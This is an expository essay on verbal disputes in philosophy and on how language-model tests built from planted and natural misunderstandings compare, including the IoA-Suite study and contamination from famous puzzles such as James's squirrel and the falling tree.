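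The same person's usage can also vary. *Centroid analysis* describes research by Johns on the writing of 500 Reddit users, which found that word meanings differed between users and also between topics for a single user. Rolf, by contrast, always uses one definition of "working". *Mind Melds* points out that people could not share a language without some agreement in their concepts, so the variation must have limits.

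In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) had 125 people define nine everyday concepts by completing sentences such as "A plant is...". A language model converted each definition into a list of numbers, giving similar definitions similar numbers, so the researchers could measure the distance between any two people's definitions. Between 65% and 73% of the variation in these distances came from consistent differences between individuals, with some people's definitions reliably further from everyone else's. Some of this variation may come from unusual phrasing, and four fifths of the participants were not native English speakers.

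Their other result is more relevant to verbal disputes. Participants also chose which of two descriptions better matched their understanding of a concept, for instance a tall oak or a small potted orchid for "plant". Durstewitz and Buehler predicted each choice by checking which description was closer to the person's definition. They were right 63.0% of the time, compared with 60.6% when they used another participant's definition instead. So a person's own definition predicted how they would apply the word only slightly better than someone else's did. The method may be too crude to detect a stronger link, but earlier researchers had also struggled to find one.

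### Ishmael's fish

The philosophy of verbal disputes has to allow for people who cannot define their words. Chalmers uses an example from Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick*, whose narrator, Ishmael, insists that the whale is a fish. Ishmael knows that the naturalist Linnaeus disagrees, and accepts his evidence that whales have lungs and warm blood, but concludes that these traits are how whales differ from *other* fish.

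Ishmael and Linnaeus may agree on everything about whales, including that they look like typical fish but resemble mammals in the ways that matter to science. They differ over whether the word "fish" should be applied based on appearance or biology, but Chalmers points out that neither needs to have a clear definition of it.

He uses the case to reject a common proposal that a dispute is verbal if the parties agree once each side's definition replaces the disputed word. This often works as a check, but it cannot be a requirement if some verbal disputes involve words that the parties cannot define. In Chalmers's own account, beliefs about meaning may be tacit, so a person can sort animals by such a belief without being able to put it into words. Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd recount a similar example from a 1964 obscenity case, in which US Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart said that he could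 not define pornography but knew it when he saw it.

People can therefore know that somebody else uses a word differently without knowing what they themselves mean by it. Ishmael knows that Linnaeus would not call a whale a fish, but he might still struggle to say what makes something a fish.

Rolf has a definition because his author gave him one, and his complaint that not one bag has gone to a shop reflects it. A real Rolf might say only that the place doesn't feel like a working mill, or give a reason that has little to do with how he uses the word. To find out what he meant, we might have to ask him about other mills, such as one that grinds only for its owner or one that sells flour but runs on an electric motor. Real disputants have no reason to work through such cases for a reader's benefit. A model that has learned to treat a speaker's first reason as a clue to his definition would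 do well on the planted dispute but might misread the real Rolf.

The characters may be even less like real people if a language model writes both. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) uses the human data from Marti and colleagues for comparison and finds that alignment training, which shapes a model's behaviour to suit people's preferences, reduces the diversity of its concepts. Two characters written by such a model may mean different things by the planted word but almost the same thing by every other word.

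### When somebody asks what a word means

Instead of planting mismatches, researchers can collect conversations in which real speakers noticed a problem with a word. In a word meaning negotiation, one person uses a word, another openly queries or challenges it, and they discuss what it means. A negotiation can begin because someone doesn't understand the word or because the speakers disagree about what it *should* mean. In *Toward the Automatic Detection of Word Meaning Negotiation Indicators in Conversation*, Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2025) trained models to find the query that starts the discussion.

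Their data came from a collection of telephone calls, the British National Corpus (which includes conversations, interviews and lectures) and a Reddit debate forum. The collection was compiled by searching for expressions such as "What do you mean by...?", and two experts checked the results by hand. It contained 404 negotiations and 203 cases in which somebody queried a word but nobody pursued the question. With a few related cases added, there were 661 positive examples and 7,118 negative ones.

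The best model was RoBERTa-large, a fairly small language model from 2019 that the researchers trained for this task. Its F1 score was 0.49 out of 1. Of the sentences it flagged, 44% were real queries, and it found 55% of the queries in the test. Three open general-purpose models, which received only instructions and in most cases a few examples, scored between 0.06 and 0.12, no better than a simple phrase-matching program. The largest of the three was Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, so these results are poor evidence about today's best models.

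Garí Soler and colleagues also tried their trained models on conversations in which the original search had found nothing. They checked 600 of the models' predictions by hand, concentrating on utterances that the models had flagged or classified with low confidence. Only eight of the 600 were real queries about a word. The models had flagged four of those eight and wrongly flagged 160 others.

### The mismatches nobody notices

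Even a perfect detector of such queries might not help find verbal disputes that the speakers have missed. A mismatch usually got into this collection only if somebody noticed it and mentioned it in words that the search would catch. A better search would help only with the wording. If Ines and Rolf each go home convinced that the other is wrong about the mill, and neither has asked what "working" means, there is no query to find. The same is true of work meetings that end in false agreement.

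Testing a model only on mismatches that people noticed creates a selection problem, because these are probably easier to recognise than the ones people miss. The model could score well just by recognising that one of the speakers had already asked whether they meant different things.

Collecting more transcripts in the same way would not solve this. The ecologists' formula would not solve it either, because it estimates how many species the traps could have caught but missed, which leaves out any species that never enters them.

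Examples from philosophy have a similar bias, since a dispute becomes known as verbal only after somebody has diagnosed it. Chalmers thinks philosophers recognise the verbal disputes in their own debates "too rarely". If so, the known cases may be the easiest to spot. Planting avoids this bias because an author can create a mismatch that neither character notices.

### Are philosophers more careful?

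Philosophers might object that survey respondents and Reddit users are a poor guide to them. They define their terms, draw distinctions professionally, and have years to find out what their opponents mean. Chalmers describes the participants in the free will debate as relatively sophisticated about verbal disputes. Training can also change how people think about a word. Marti and colleagues cite research showing that philosophers view "knowledge" differently from other people, and shared training might make philosophers think about a word more alike.

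However, experts with different training can differ more in what they mean by a word. Scientific American's *People Have Very Different Understandings of Even the Simplest Words* describes workshops run by the neuroscientist Kris De Meyer for people who work on climate change and finance. Climate scientists tend to think of uncertainty as something they can quantify and of risk as harmful consequences, many of which they can't quantify. For economists, risk is quantifiable and uncertainty is closer to doubt. De Meyer says the two groups think they understand each other's terms but don't.

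One organiser explained both meanings of "risk" to a group and gave them coloured lenses as a reminder of which one a speaker was using. This worked for about half an hour, and two hours later they had forgotten the difference. This is only an anecdote, and it may not carry over to two philosophers in the same subfield, who have more in common than a climate scientist and an economist. But it suggests that people can accept a definition and then slip back into their old usage. A philosopher who defines "free" on page 2 of an article may have returned to their old usage by page 20.

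A definition also relies on other words, so Noor and Tom could define "organism" identically and still talk past each other. Two philosophers who both define free will as the ability to do otherwise could likewise mean different things by "ability".

The objection is probably right about the simplest cases, where one word has two meanings and each side can state its own in a sentence. Careful authors and referees will often catch such a difference before publication. But most planted disputes are of this kind. The verbal disputes that survive among careful philosophers are more likely to depend on words that nobody thought to define, which makes them less like the dispute about the mill.

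## What did a direct comparison of planted and natural misunderstandings find?

Liu and colleagues seem to be the only researchers who have tested the same systems on both planted and natural misunderstandings. Their planted test, IoA-Suite (IoA stands for "illusion of alignment"), consists of invented meetings whose participants wrongly believe they agree. The researchers then tested three systems on 18 real meetings. The results are the closest evidence there is on whether a score on planted cases carries over to natural ones, although nobody in these meetings is arguing, so they are not verbal disputes.

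### How IoA-Suite works

GPT-5.4 builds each invented meeting around the title and abstract of a real publication. It is instructed to create mismatches so natural that even a careful participant would not think to ask for clarification. It is also told to avoid differences that are only about priorities and to favour differences about what something is or how it works.

The test set has 300 dialogues. Two PhD students rated 60 of them, which contained 240 mismatches. They gave the mismatches 2.66 out of 3 for subtlety and the dialogues 2.39 out of 3 for naturalness, where 3 means a dialogue could pass for a real transcript.

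In one dialogue, Nina manages a product that detects insider trading, and Leo is a data scientist. Analysts have complained about repetitive alerts, so the two agree to "refresh the graph". Nina means that Leo should rerun the existing program on recent data with cleaner filters, but Leo thinks they have agreed to change how the program builds the graph. They also agree to check the result on "the last two weeks", but have different two-week periods in mind.

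A model under test wrote multiple-choice questions about this meeting, including one about what Nina and Leo each assumed refreshing the graph would do. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, plays Nina and Leo in turn, with access to their private assumptions, and picks the answers. Nina chooses an update of the latest data, and Leo chooses a change to the graph's structure. In the Torch example, a question about which software the engineer should learn would have exposed the mismatch in the same way, a week before the handoff failed.

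The indirect method makes sense because people who don't know that they disagree cannot report the disagreement, but they can still give different answers when asked what they agreed to do.

Different answers are not enough to earn credit. GPT-5.4, acting as a filter, also checks that the difference is real and not a product of badly worded options, that the conversation kept it hidden, and that no earlier question had already exposed it. Finally, it checks whether the difference matches a planted mismatch. If *h* questions hit planted mismatches, *x* questions fail, and the dialogue contains *m* planted mismatches, then

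precision = h / (h + x),  recall = h / m,  F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A genuine difference that nobody planted counts neither for the model nor against it.

Liu and colleagues also trained a detector, IoA-Prober-8B. They first trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on questions that GPT-5.4 had written for 300 planted dialogues. They then used reinforcement learning on 1,200 planted dialogues, with F1 as the reward. For Nina and Leo's meeting, IoA-Prober-8B generated five questions. Four matched the four planted mismatches and one was redundant, so its precision was 80%, its recall 100% and its F1 score 89.

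GPT-5.4 wrote twelve questions about the same meeting and scored zero. Nina and Leo gave the same answer to six of them. The other six exposed real differences between the two but earned no credit, because three concerned planted mismatches that the filter classified as already revealed in the conversation, and three concerned differences that nobody had planted.

### What the scores depend on

GPT-5.4 did better on the full test. It scored 49.5 when it wrote questions and 32.2 when Liu and colleagues asked it directly for the hidden disagreements. Qwen3-8B scored 28.0, the lowest of the nine existing models, and the trained prober scored 51.8.

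These figures will soon be out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*) and has since released the GPT-6 models that Wu and Xiao tested. Newer models may well do better, but the comparison between planted and real meetings is still informative because the same three systems were tested on both.

Private information raised the scores far more than a better model did. GPT-5.4 scored 74.1 when it could also read the speakers' inner thoughts, and 84.4 when it had their priorities and assumptions as well. The inner thoughts largely give away the answer, because the speakers spell out what they mean in them. With all of this information, even Qwen3-8B scored 76.4, and the gap between it and GPT-5.4 shrank from 21.5 points to 8.0. Most of the original gap therefore probably came from how well each model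 inferred or guessed what the transcript left out.

Readers could not infer some of the misunderstandings from the transcripts alone. For example, two colleagues in a meeting about an investment strategy agree on an "internal pilot", but one means a simulated portfolio and the other means an account with real money. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the transcript contains no evidence either way.

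A detector could still suspect the phrase and ask about it, as GPT-5.4 did. But one of the answer options it wrote, "seeded model portfolio or shadow strategy", seems to cover both readings. Both participants chose that option, so GPT-5.4 lost the point even though it had found the right phrase. A score on IoA-Suite therefore depends partly on skill at writing questions, which a model would not need to diagnose a written dispute between two philosophers.

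The same problem complicates another experiment, in which Liu and colleagues tested whether a detector could succeed just by looking for ambiguous words. In the crudest version, a program picked the four noun phrases with the most dictionary senses, and GPT-5.4 wrote questions about them. This version scored only 2.2. In a better version, a model chose the four expressions that seemed most open to different interpretations and wrote questions about those.

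| Model | Questions about the four most ambiguous expressions | Questions about anything |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.7 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.9 | 43.0 |

Liu and colleagues' conclusion that finding hidden disagreement takes more than finding ambiguous expressions is plausible, but Gemini lost only 3.1 points when it was limited to such expressions. GPT-5.4 had picked out the planted expressions almost as often as Gemini (43.8% against 50.0%). Its score dropped sharply, mainly because its options often listed senses of a phrase so general that both participants' interpretations fit the same one.

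In a verbal dispute, a model can detect that "working" is ambiguous and still fail to identify which two meanings Ines and Rolf have in mind. A dictionary may not help, since the difference between a mill that turns and a mill that sells flour is finer than the distinctions most entries make.

### Planted and real mismatches by type

For the real meetings, Liu and colleagues recruited 43 people who already worked together, mostly on machine learning, medical AI and software. The 18 meetings lasted 35 minutes on average. Qwen3-8B, GPT-5.4 and the prober each wrote a set of questions from the transcript, and the participants answered all three sets without knowing which system wrote which. They then saw where their answers differed and said whether each difference was a genuine hidden disagreement.

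A case counted as validated if at least one participant accepted it. There were 116 validated cases, or 87 after merging duplicates, because different detectors sometimes found the same disagreement. Liu and colleagues sorted all 116, along with the planted mismatches, into six types, with a small remainder.

| Type | What the participants differ over | Planted | Real | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
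| Definitional | What a term means | 24.2% | 18.1% | 6.1 |
| Referential | Which particular thing they are talking about | 15.8% | 2.6% | 13.2 |
| Criterial | What standard shows that a shared goal has been met | 23.3% | 31.9% | 8.6 |
| Scopal | What a task includes | 18.2% | 16.4% | 1.8 |
| Presuppositional | Knowledge or decisions that only one of them takes for granted | 4.8% | 7.8% | 3.0 |
| Procedural | How to carry out what they agreed | 13.3% | 20.7% | 7.4 |
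| Other | | 0.2% | 2.6% | 2.4 |

The differences add up to 42.5 points. The distance between the two distributions is half of that, about 21 points, because any excess in one type appears again as a shortfall in the others. Roughly a fifth of the planted mismatches would have to change type for the two mixes to match.

Liu and colleagues describe the two patterns as broadly similar. A random sample of 116 planted cases would differ from the full planted set by about 8 points on average, so chance accounts for some of the 21-point distance between the patterns but is unlikely to account for all of it. The largest single difference is too big to dismiss, since referential mismatches make up nearly one in six of the planted cases but only three of the 116 real ones.

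The detectors' weaknesses might explain part of this. All three had the most trouble finding referential mismatches in IoA-Suite, and the real sample contains only what they found. But if real meetings had the same mix of types as the planted set, and each detector found each type as often as it did there, about 10% or 11% of its finds would still be referential. A likelier reason is that people who have worked together for some time usually know which document or version a colleague means, while two characters invented for one conversation have no such history.

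Definitional mismatches, the kind closest to verbal disputes, are also somewhat rarer in the real meetings than in the planted dialogues. This difference may mean little, because the recipe for the planted dialogues requires at least one mismatch over a term in each. With about four mismatches per dialogue, that requirement alone would make around a quarter of them terminological.

Definitional and criterial mismatches are also hard to tell apart. Ines and Rolf could belong to either type, since they mean different things by "working" and also apply different standards to a shared goal. Together, the two types make up 47.5% of the planted mismatches and 50.0% of the real ones. The apparent shortage of definitional cases could therefore come from how the classifiers separated the two types, especially since the real cases had no author's record of what each person meant.

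### Did the planted scores predict the real ones?

If scores on planted meetings predicted performance on real ones well, a system that scored much higher on IoA-Suite would also find many more disagreements in the real meetings.

| | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.4 | IoA-Prober-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on planted dialogues | 28.0 | 49.5 | 51.8 |
| Planted mismatches found (recall) | 23.3% | 57.7% | 53.9% |
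| Real disagreements per meeting that at least one participant accepted | 1.67 | 1.89 | 2.89 |
| The same, accepted by a majority | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.89 |
| The same, accepted by everyone | 0.72 | 0.61 | 1.22 |

By F1, the systems finish in the same order on both tests, but the gaps between them are not proportional. GPT-5.4 led Qwen3-8B by 21.5 points on the planted dialogues but by only 0.22 finds per real meeting, or four finds over all 18 meetings. The prober led GPT-5.4 by only 2.3 points on the planted dialogues, a gap small enough to be chance, yet it found one more disagreement per real meeting. If the gaps were proportional, it would have found only about 0.02 more per meeting.

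The agreement in order is also weak evidence. Three systems can be ranked in only six ways, so an irrelevant test would produce the same order by chance a sixth of the time. The order also depends on the measure. Liu and colleagues report that it stays the same under stricter rules for accepting a case, but when everyone in the meeting had to accept it, Qwen3-8B overtook GPT-5.4, with 13 finds to 11. A count of finds does not penalise bad questions, so recall is arguably a fairer comparison than F1 on the planted side, and GPT-5.4 had higher recall than the prober.

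Another weakness of counting finds is that a detector can raise its count by asking more questions. On the planted dialogues, Qwen3-8B averaged 2.6 questions, the prober 4.5 and GPT-5.4 5.8. Judging by the figures, people in the real meetings gave different answers to 55 of the prober's questions, 36 of GPT-5.4's and 34 of Qwen3-8B's. Nearly all of these differences were accepted as genuine by at least one participant, whichever system wrote the question. The prober therefore had the advantage because its questions drew different answers more often.

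The two tests also had different judges. The filter in IoA-Suite approved about 62% of the prober's questions that split the two simulated participants. In the real meetings, 94.5% of the differences were accepted by at least one participant, 61.8% by a majority, and 40.0% by everyone. Whether the prober looks more or less accurate on real people depends on which of these figures we compare with the 62%.

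GPT-5.4 may also have had an advantage in IoA-Suite that it lost in the real meetings, because it wrote the planted dialogues and, as the filter, decided which differences counted. The detectors also knew the participants' roles in the planted meetings but not in the real ones. These are possible reasons why GPT-5.4's large lead over Qwen3-8B nearly disappeared, but three systems are too few to determine which of them contributed.

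The comparison between Qwen3-8B and the prober is easier to interpret, because the prober is Qwen3-8B trained on planted dialogues. Training added 1.22 finds per real meeting (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.78), and 27 of the 43 participants thought the prober's question set was the best of the three. These results are more encouraging for planting than the arithmetic experiment by Wu, Kapur and colleagues, in which training on planted errors carried over poorly to natural ones.

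But the prober may have learned more about writing questions than about noticing mismatches. After training, it found 451 planted mismatches that Qwen3-8B had missed. In 245 of these cases, Qwen3-8B had already asked about the right phrase, but its question had not worked. In the other 206, it had not asked about the right phrase. If the gain in the real meetings split the same way, less than half of it would be evidence of better detection.

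The planted scores were a better guide when the participants were language models. Liu and colleagues gave 65 puzzles to teams of three or four AI agents, with each agent holding part of the information. The agents talked, answered a detector's questions, and talked again if their answers differed. The teams solved 16 puzzles without a detector, 18 with Qwen3-8B's questions, 22 with GPT-5.4's and 23 with the prober's. As on the planted dialogues, GPT-5.4 was clearly ahead of Qwen3-8B, and the prober was barely ahead of GPT-5.4.

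One explanation is that dialogues written by a model resemble conversations between models more than they resemble conversations between people. When Liu and colleagues asked the simulated participants in IoA-Suite the same questions five times, the participants gave their usual answer about 97% of the time. People were less consistent in Marti and colleagues' study, though its questions were of a different kind. But a difference of a few puzzles is weak evidence, and the planted scores might not predict results with another set of agents.

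### From meetings to philosophy

A detector in one of these meetings has to notice that a difference exists. In a philosophical dispute, the disagreement is already apparent, and the task is to find out whether it comes from the words or the subject itself. A well-written question could show that Ines and Rolf mean different things by "working", but it would not show whether Rolf also believes in a hidden motor, which determines whether their dispute is wholly or only partly verbal.

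IoA-Suite also lacks dialogues in which the speakers understand each other, which a test of verbal disputes needs as foils. Every dialogue contains at least two mismatches, so a model loses marks for a bad question but never has to conclude that there is no mismatch. The recipe also avoids differences that are only about priorities, so it leaves out much of what makes real disputes partly verbal. For example, two people who differ over what "free" means may also differ over what matters about freedom.

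The planted mismatches survive because GPT-5.4's instructions forbid the speakers to spell out what they mean. Real speakers often correct each other. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, cites research that found people begin a repair of this sort about once every 1.4 minutes. A misunderstanding that remains at the end of a real meeting has survived this process, much as a long-running philosophical dispute has. The subtlety ratings are meant to imitate this, but they record only what a judge thinks a careful participant would miss.

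Even the real cases are a partial sample, because they include only the disagreements that the three detectors found. Recall can be measured only for the planted dialogues, where the number of mismatches is known, because nobody knows how many disagreements the 18 meetings contained. The number was probably a good deal higher than 87. If no detector found the same disagreement twice, at least 58 of the 87 turned up in only one detector's questions, and detectors that mostly find different disagreements have probably missed many others. The transcripts stayed with the participants, which protected their privacy but prevented the research team from searching for the rest.

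Participants in the meetings could say what they had meant, and could often recognise a hidden disagreement once they saw each other's answers. That advantage would be hard to reproduce in philosophy. Even so, only 46 of the 116 cases were accepted by everyone in the meeting. Philosophers would probably agree less often, since Hirsch and Sider know each other's positions well and still disagree about whether the dispute over tables is verbal.

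Nobody appears to have published a comparison like this one for philosophical disputes. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest tests of philosophical skill. The index combines three benchmarks and includes models newer than GPT-5.4. In the largest, models rate 1,461 arguments against 560 statements of a position and are scored on how closely their ratings match those of experts. The other two test whether a model's opinions are consistent and whether it can reason about problems in decision theory, such as how to act when somebody has predicted its choice.

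In August 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, and Cooper and colleagues estimated the highest achievable score at about 91. None of the three benchmarks tests whether a model can recognize when two people are talking past each other. A model that judges arguments well might also be good at this, since an argument can fail by using a word in a different sense from the position it attacks, but the index does not report such cases separately.

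Other researchers have natural material but no matching set of planted cases. Garí Soler and colleagues used Reddit arguments, which are closer to philosophy than a meeting about software is, and Allen and Groth propose a benchmark about database entries. Without planted cases to compare, neither can show whether a model that does well on planted disputes like the one about the mill also does well on natural ones.

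## Do famous examples such as the falling tree and Pluto spoil the test?

Philosophers use a small stock of examples to explain what a verbal dispute is. These are convenient test items because each comes with a familiar diagnosis. But that diagnosis is probably in a language model's training data, so a correct answer may show only that the model has memorized it.

### Three stock cases

Chalmers opens his article with a case from William James's *Pragmatism* (1907). A man walks quickly round a tree with a squirrel on its trunk, but the squirrel moves too, always keeping the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? James replies that it depends on what "going round" means. If it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, the man does go round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it and on its left, he doesn't, because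 the squirrel keeps its front towards him. James says that once we make this distinction, "there is no occasion for any farther dispute."

The second case is the old question of whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. One person says yes, because the fall makes the air vibrate. Another says no, because nobody has the experience of hearing anything. They agree that the air vibrated and that nobody was there.

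Pluto is a more recent example. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet in our solar system must orbit the Sun, be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition because it shares its region with many other icy bodies, so astronomers reclassified it as a dwarf planet. Some people still call it a planet, though they may agree with the astronomers about its size, its shape and the bodies near it.

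### The stock cases are less tidy than they look

James's explanation doesn't fit every version of the squirrel dispute. In what Chalmers calls the deferential squirrel case, both speakers intend "go round" to mean whatever it means in their community, and the community has only one relevant meaning, so they mean the same thing. If that meaning is the one about compass points, whoever says that the man doesn't go round the squirrel is wrong.

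Like the dispute about whether Sue lied, this dispute over "go round" is broadly but not narrowly verbal, because it arises from a mistake about what the phrase means. A model that repeated James's explanation, that each side is right in its own sense, would give the label Chalmers wants, but for a reason that is false here. If the answer key recorded only the label, graders could not use it to detect the model's error.

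Chalmers thinks that if the parties to the Pluto dispute ban the word "planet", it may be hard to find anything they still disagree about. But they may still disagree about whether astronomers should use words in the way most useful to science or respect tradition. Chalmers's method excludes such questions about usage, even though a metalinguistic negotiation over Pluto may really be about them.

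The method also excludes ordinary facts that affect the dispute only through the meaning of "planet". Suppose two people agree that the president of the astronomical society decides what "planet" means, but disagree about who the president is. Settling that would end their argument about Pluto, but it is still a verbal one. A model that treated any underlying factual disagreement as evidence that a dispute isn't verbal would get this case wrong.

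The falling tree example has its own complication. Suppose a mouse was sitting near the tree, and two people both use "sound" to mean an experience of hearing. If only one of them thinks that mice have experiences, they can disagree about whether the tree made a sound even though they mean the same thing by the word.

Even the sentence about the squirrel can express a substantive dispute. Chalmers imagines two people who agree that the man goes round some animal but disagree about whether it is a squirrel or a mouse. So a test item that gives only the famous story, without saying what the disputants believe, doesn't contain enough information to diagnose the dispute. The examiner may not notice this, because they too remember the usual diagnosis.

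### How a model can know the answer without working it out

Contamination is plausible here because the squirrel story and its diagnosis usually appear together. In his article, Chalmers calls the squirrel "perhaps the most famous case of a verbal dispute in philosophy" just before telling the story. A set of his slides gives the two sides' lines and then James's reply. A model trained on such texts can learn to associate a man, a squirrel and a tree with the answer "verbal" without considering what either speaker means.

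Finding an example online does not prove that a model has memorised it, as *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out about exam questions. As a different check, that study had GPT-4o write two new versions of each of 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions. One version changed all the wording but kept the answer. The other described the main people or things in the question without naming them. If a model's accuracy falls when only the wording changes, it was probably relying on familiar wording.

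A test author can do the same with the stock cases. An item that copies James's text is the most obviously contaminated. A paraphrase keeps the man, the squirrel and the tree but changes the wording, so a search for copied text would miss it. Calling Pluto "the body Clyde Tombaugh discovered in 1930" removes the name but hardly hides which argument is meant.

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) raises a similar concern about a prompt that begins "You know the Trolley Problem" and asks whether to pull the lever. The name could trigger a trained default, so one variant describes the runaway trolley and the people on the tracks instead, though a model could recognise that description too.

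It is harder to say whether a new item with the same plot is contaminated. Suppose a boat sails round a small island while a searchlight in the middle turns to follow it. Does the boat go round the searchlight? None of James's characters or wording is left, but his distinction applies exactly. A model that thinks of the squirrel and solves the problem by analogy hasn't cheated, since people learn from examples in the same way. The model would be mistaken only if it applied the analogy to a dispute it didn't fit, such as one about whether the boat ever left the harbour.

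Another check is to remove information needed to solve a problem. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) did this with 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which solvers work out how an unfamiliar language works from translated examples. With some of the examples deleted, three leading models still produced answers that could not be derived from the rest. They may have memorised the published solutions or guessed from languages they knew better, and the study does not distinguish between the two.

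For the falling tree, the equivalent is a dialogue containing only "It made a sound" and "No, it didn't." Neither line shows what the speaker means by "sound", so a model that confidently assigns vibration to one speaker and experience to the other has supplied both meanings itself. Its answer may be a good guess about how this argument usually goes, but it isn't based on what these two speakers said.

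### What happens when somebody changes a famous puzzle

No published experiment seems to alter famous verbal disputes in this way, but several alter riddles and logic puzzles. The closest is *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026). In one of its examples, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. This is possible because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so "Friday" can mean the day.

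This change suits the study of verbal disputes because a word with two relevant meanings in the original needs only one in the altered version. If a model still answers that the horse is called Friday, it has found an ambiguity because the usual version of the story contains one.

Fascendini and colleagues wrote 30 such pairs and gave every item to nine models ten times, without extended reasoning. The models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles but only 50.7% on the altered ones. The table shows some individual results, along with results from a memory test in which each model had to continue an original riddle word for word from its first 40%.

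| | Riddles continued almost word for word | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| People | | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Models that remembered the riddles better tended to be more accurate on the originals and less accurate on the altered versions. But Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still answered most of the altered ones correctly. A model can evidently memorize a famous example and still detect changes to its details. Reciting the text is also a narrow test of memory, since a model might have learned that the squirrel dispute is verbal without being able to quote James.

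The human figures come from 100 adults who each answered six items. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers to riddles that a participant already knew, but this removed only eight answers, far too few to explain why people did so much worse than the models on the originals. Some of the altered questions are odd. One describes a boat full of people with more than one person on board and asks how that is possible. A reader may reasonably suspect a trick, so not every unnecessary trick answer shows that a model failed to read the question.

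*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses a control that deals with part of this problem. It makes 97 well-known puzzles trivial by changing a few details. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, so they can never all become the same colour. But if there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all end up maroon.

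OpenAI's o3 solved 87.6% of the original puzzles and 74.2% of the trivial ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 93.8% and 62.9%. For 64 of the trivial puzzles, Malek and colleagues also wrote versions with the same logic but a new story, such as football fans who change teams when they meet. All nine models tested on these did better with the new story, by 5 to 19 percentage points. The models could therefore solve some problems that they got wrong when the wording resembled a famous puzzle, but o3 gained only 5 points, or about three puzzles.

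Changing the story has the opposite effect when the famous answer is still correct. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight models, with and without reasoning, on well-known paradoxes of probability. Disguising the paradoxes lowered performance by more than 20% on average. Some of the stronger models still recognised the original problem, so this drop is only a rough measure of how much familiarity had helped.

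Avena and colleagues also wrote a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the usual answer is wrong. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door with no prize behind it, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. In the new version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host can't tell from the other. The host randomly opens one of the unchosen doors that hide a sheep, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

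The host was certain to reveal the ordinary sheep if the contestant had picked the special one, but had only a 50% chance of revealing it if the contestant had picked the car. The contestant is therefore twice as likely to have the special sheep as the car and should not switch, but several models answered "switch".

### Does reasoning help, and do the newest models still do this?

Models that write out their reasoning before answering have often coped better with changed puzzles. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, with correct answers that differed from the originals. Models were almost perfect on the original puzzles. On the variants, o3, which reasons first, scored 59.7% and GPT-4o, which doesn't, scored 29.5%. In the study by Avena and colleagues, the models whose performance fell most with the disguises were also mainly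 those that don't reason first.

But a longer train of thought also gives a model more room to pursue the wrong analogy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes models that explicitly recognised that a trivial question resembled a famous paradox, such as the birthday paradox, and then applied a complicated solution to the question.

A model's handling of a trick question can change quickly. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, a blog post by chorrocks, describes an April 2026 test in which DeepSeek R1 reached the correct answer in its reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and abandoned that answer. In May, after an update, the model still treated the question as a riddle but kept the correct answer. One question can't show whether the update improved the model's reading in general or only its handling of similar questions. Once a trick question is public, a later model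 may have learned the trick.

The 2025 scores are out of date, and even GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are no longer the newest models. None of the altered-puzzle experiments tested a GPT-6 model. Wu and Xiao found that GPT-6-astra almost always followed a new definition given in the prompt, which is encouraging because it means the model can set a familiar meaning aside. But their prompt announced the change, whereas an altered version of the falling tree would not. The scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro (86.0%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (34.6%) suggest that the problem is not inevitable but that test authors shouldn't assume a strong model is free of it.

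### A two-by-two test

A test can measure this tendency directly by independently varying whether the plot is famous and whether the dispute is verbal. The dispute about the mill and its foil can supply the unfamiliar items. In the famous ones, Greta can say that the tree made a sound and Sam can say that it didn't.

| | Verbal dispute | Substantive dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Famous plot | Greta means vibration and Sam means an experience of hearing. They agree that the air vibrated and that nobody heard it. | Both mean vibration. Sam thinks the tree sank so slowly into deep snow that the air never vibrated, and Greta thinks it did. |
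| Unknown plot | Ines and Rolf mean different things by a "working" mill but agree about the stones and the sales. | Both mean that water drives the stones, but Rolf thinks a hidden motor does. |

Sam is probably wrong about falling trees, but his dispute with Greta is still substantive, because they would disagree about whether the air vibrated even if they stopped using the word "sound". A model that labels every famous example verbal would score 100% on the first, verbal version of their argument and 0% on this one.

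Suppose the same model reads unfamiliar disputes carefully and gets 90% of them right. If the test has equal numbers of each kind of item but leaves out the famous substantive ones, the model scores about 93%, so its memory has raised its score. If the test includes them, the score falls to 70%.

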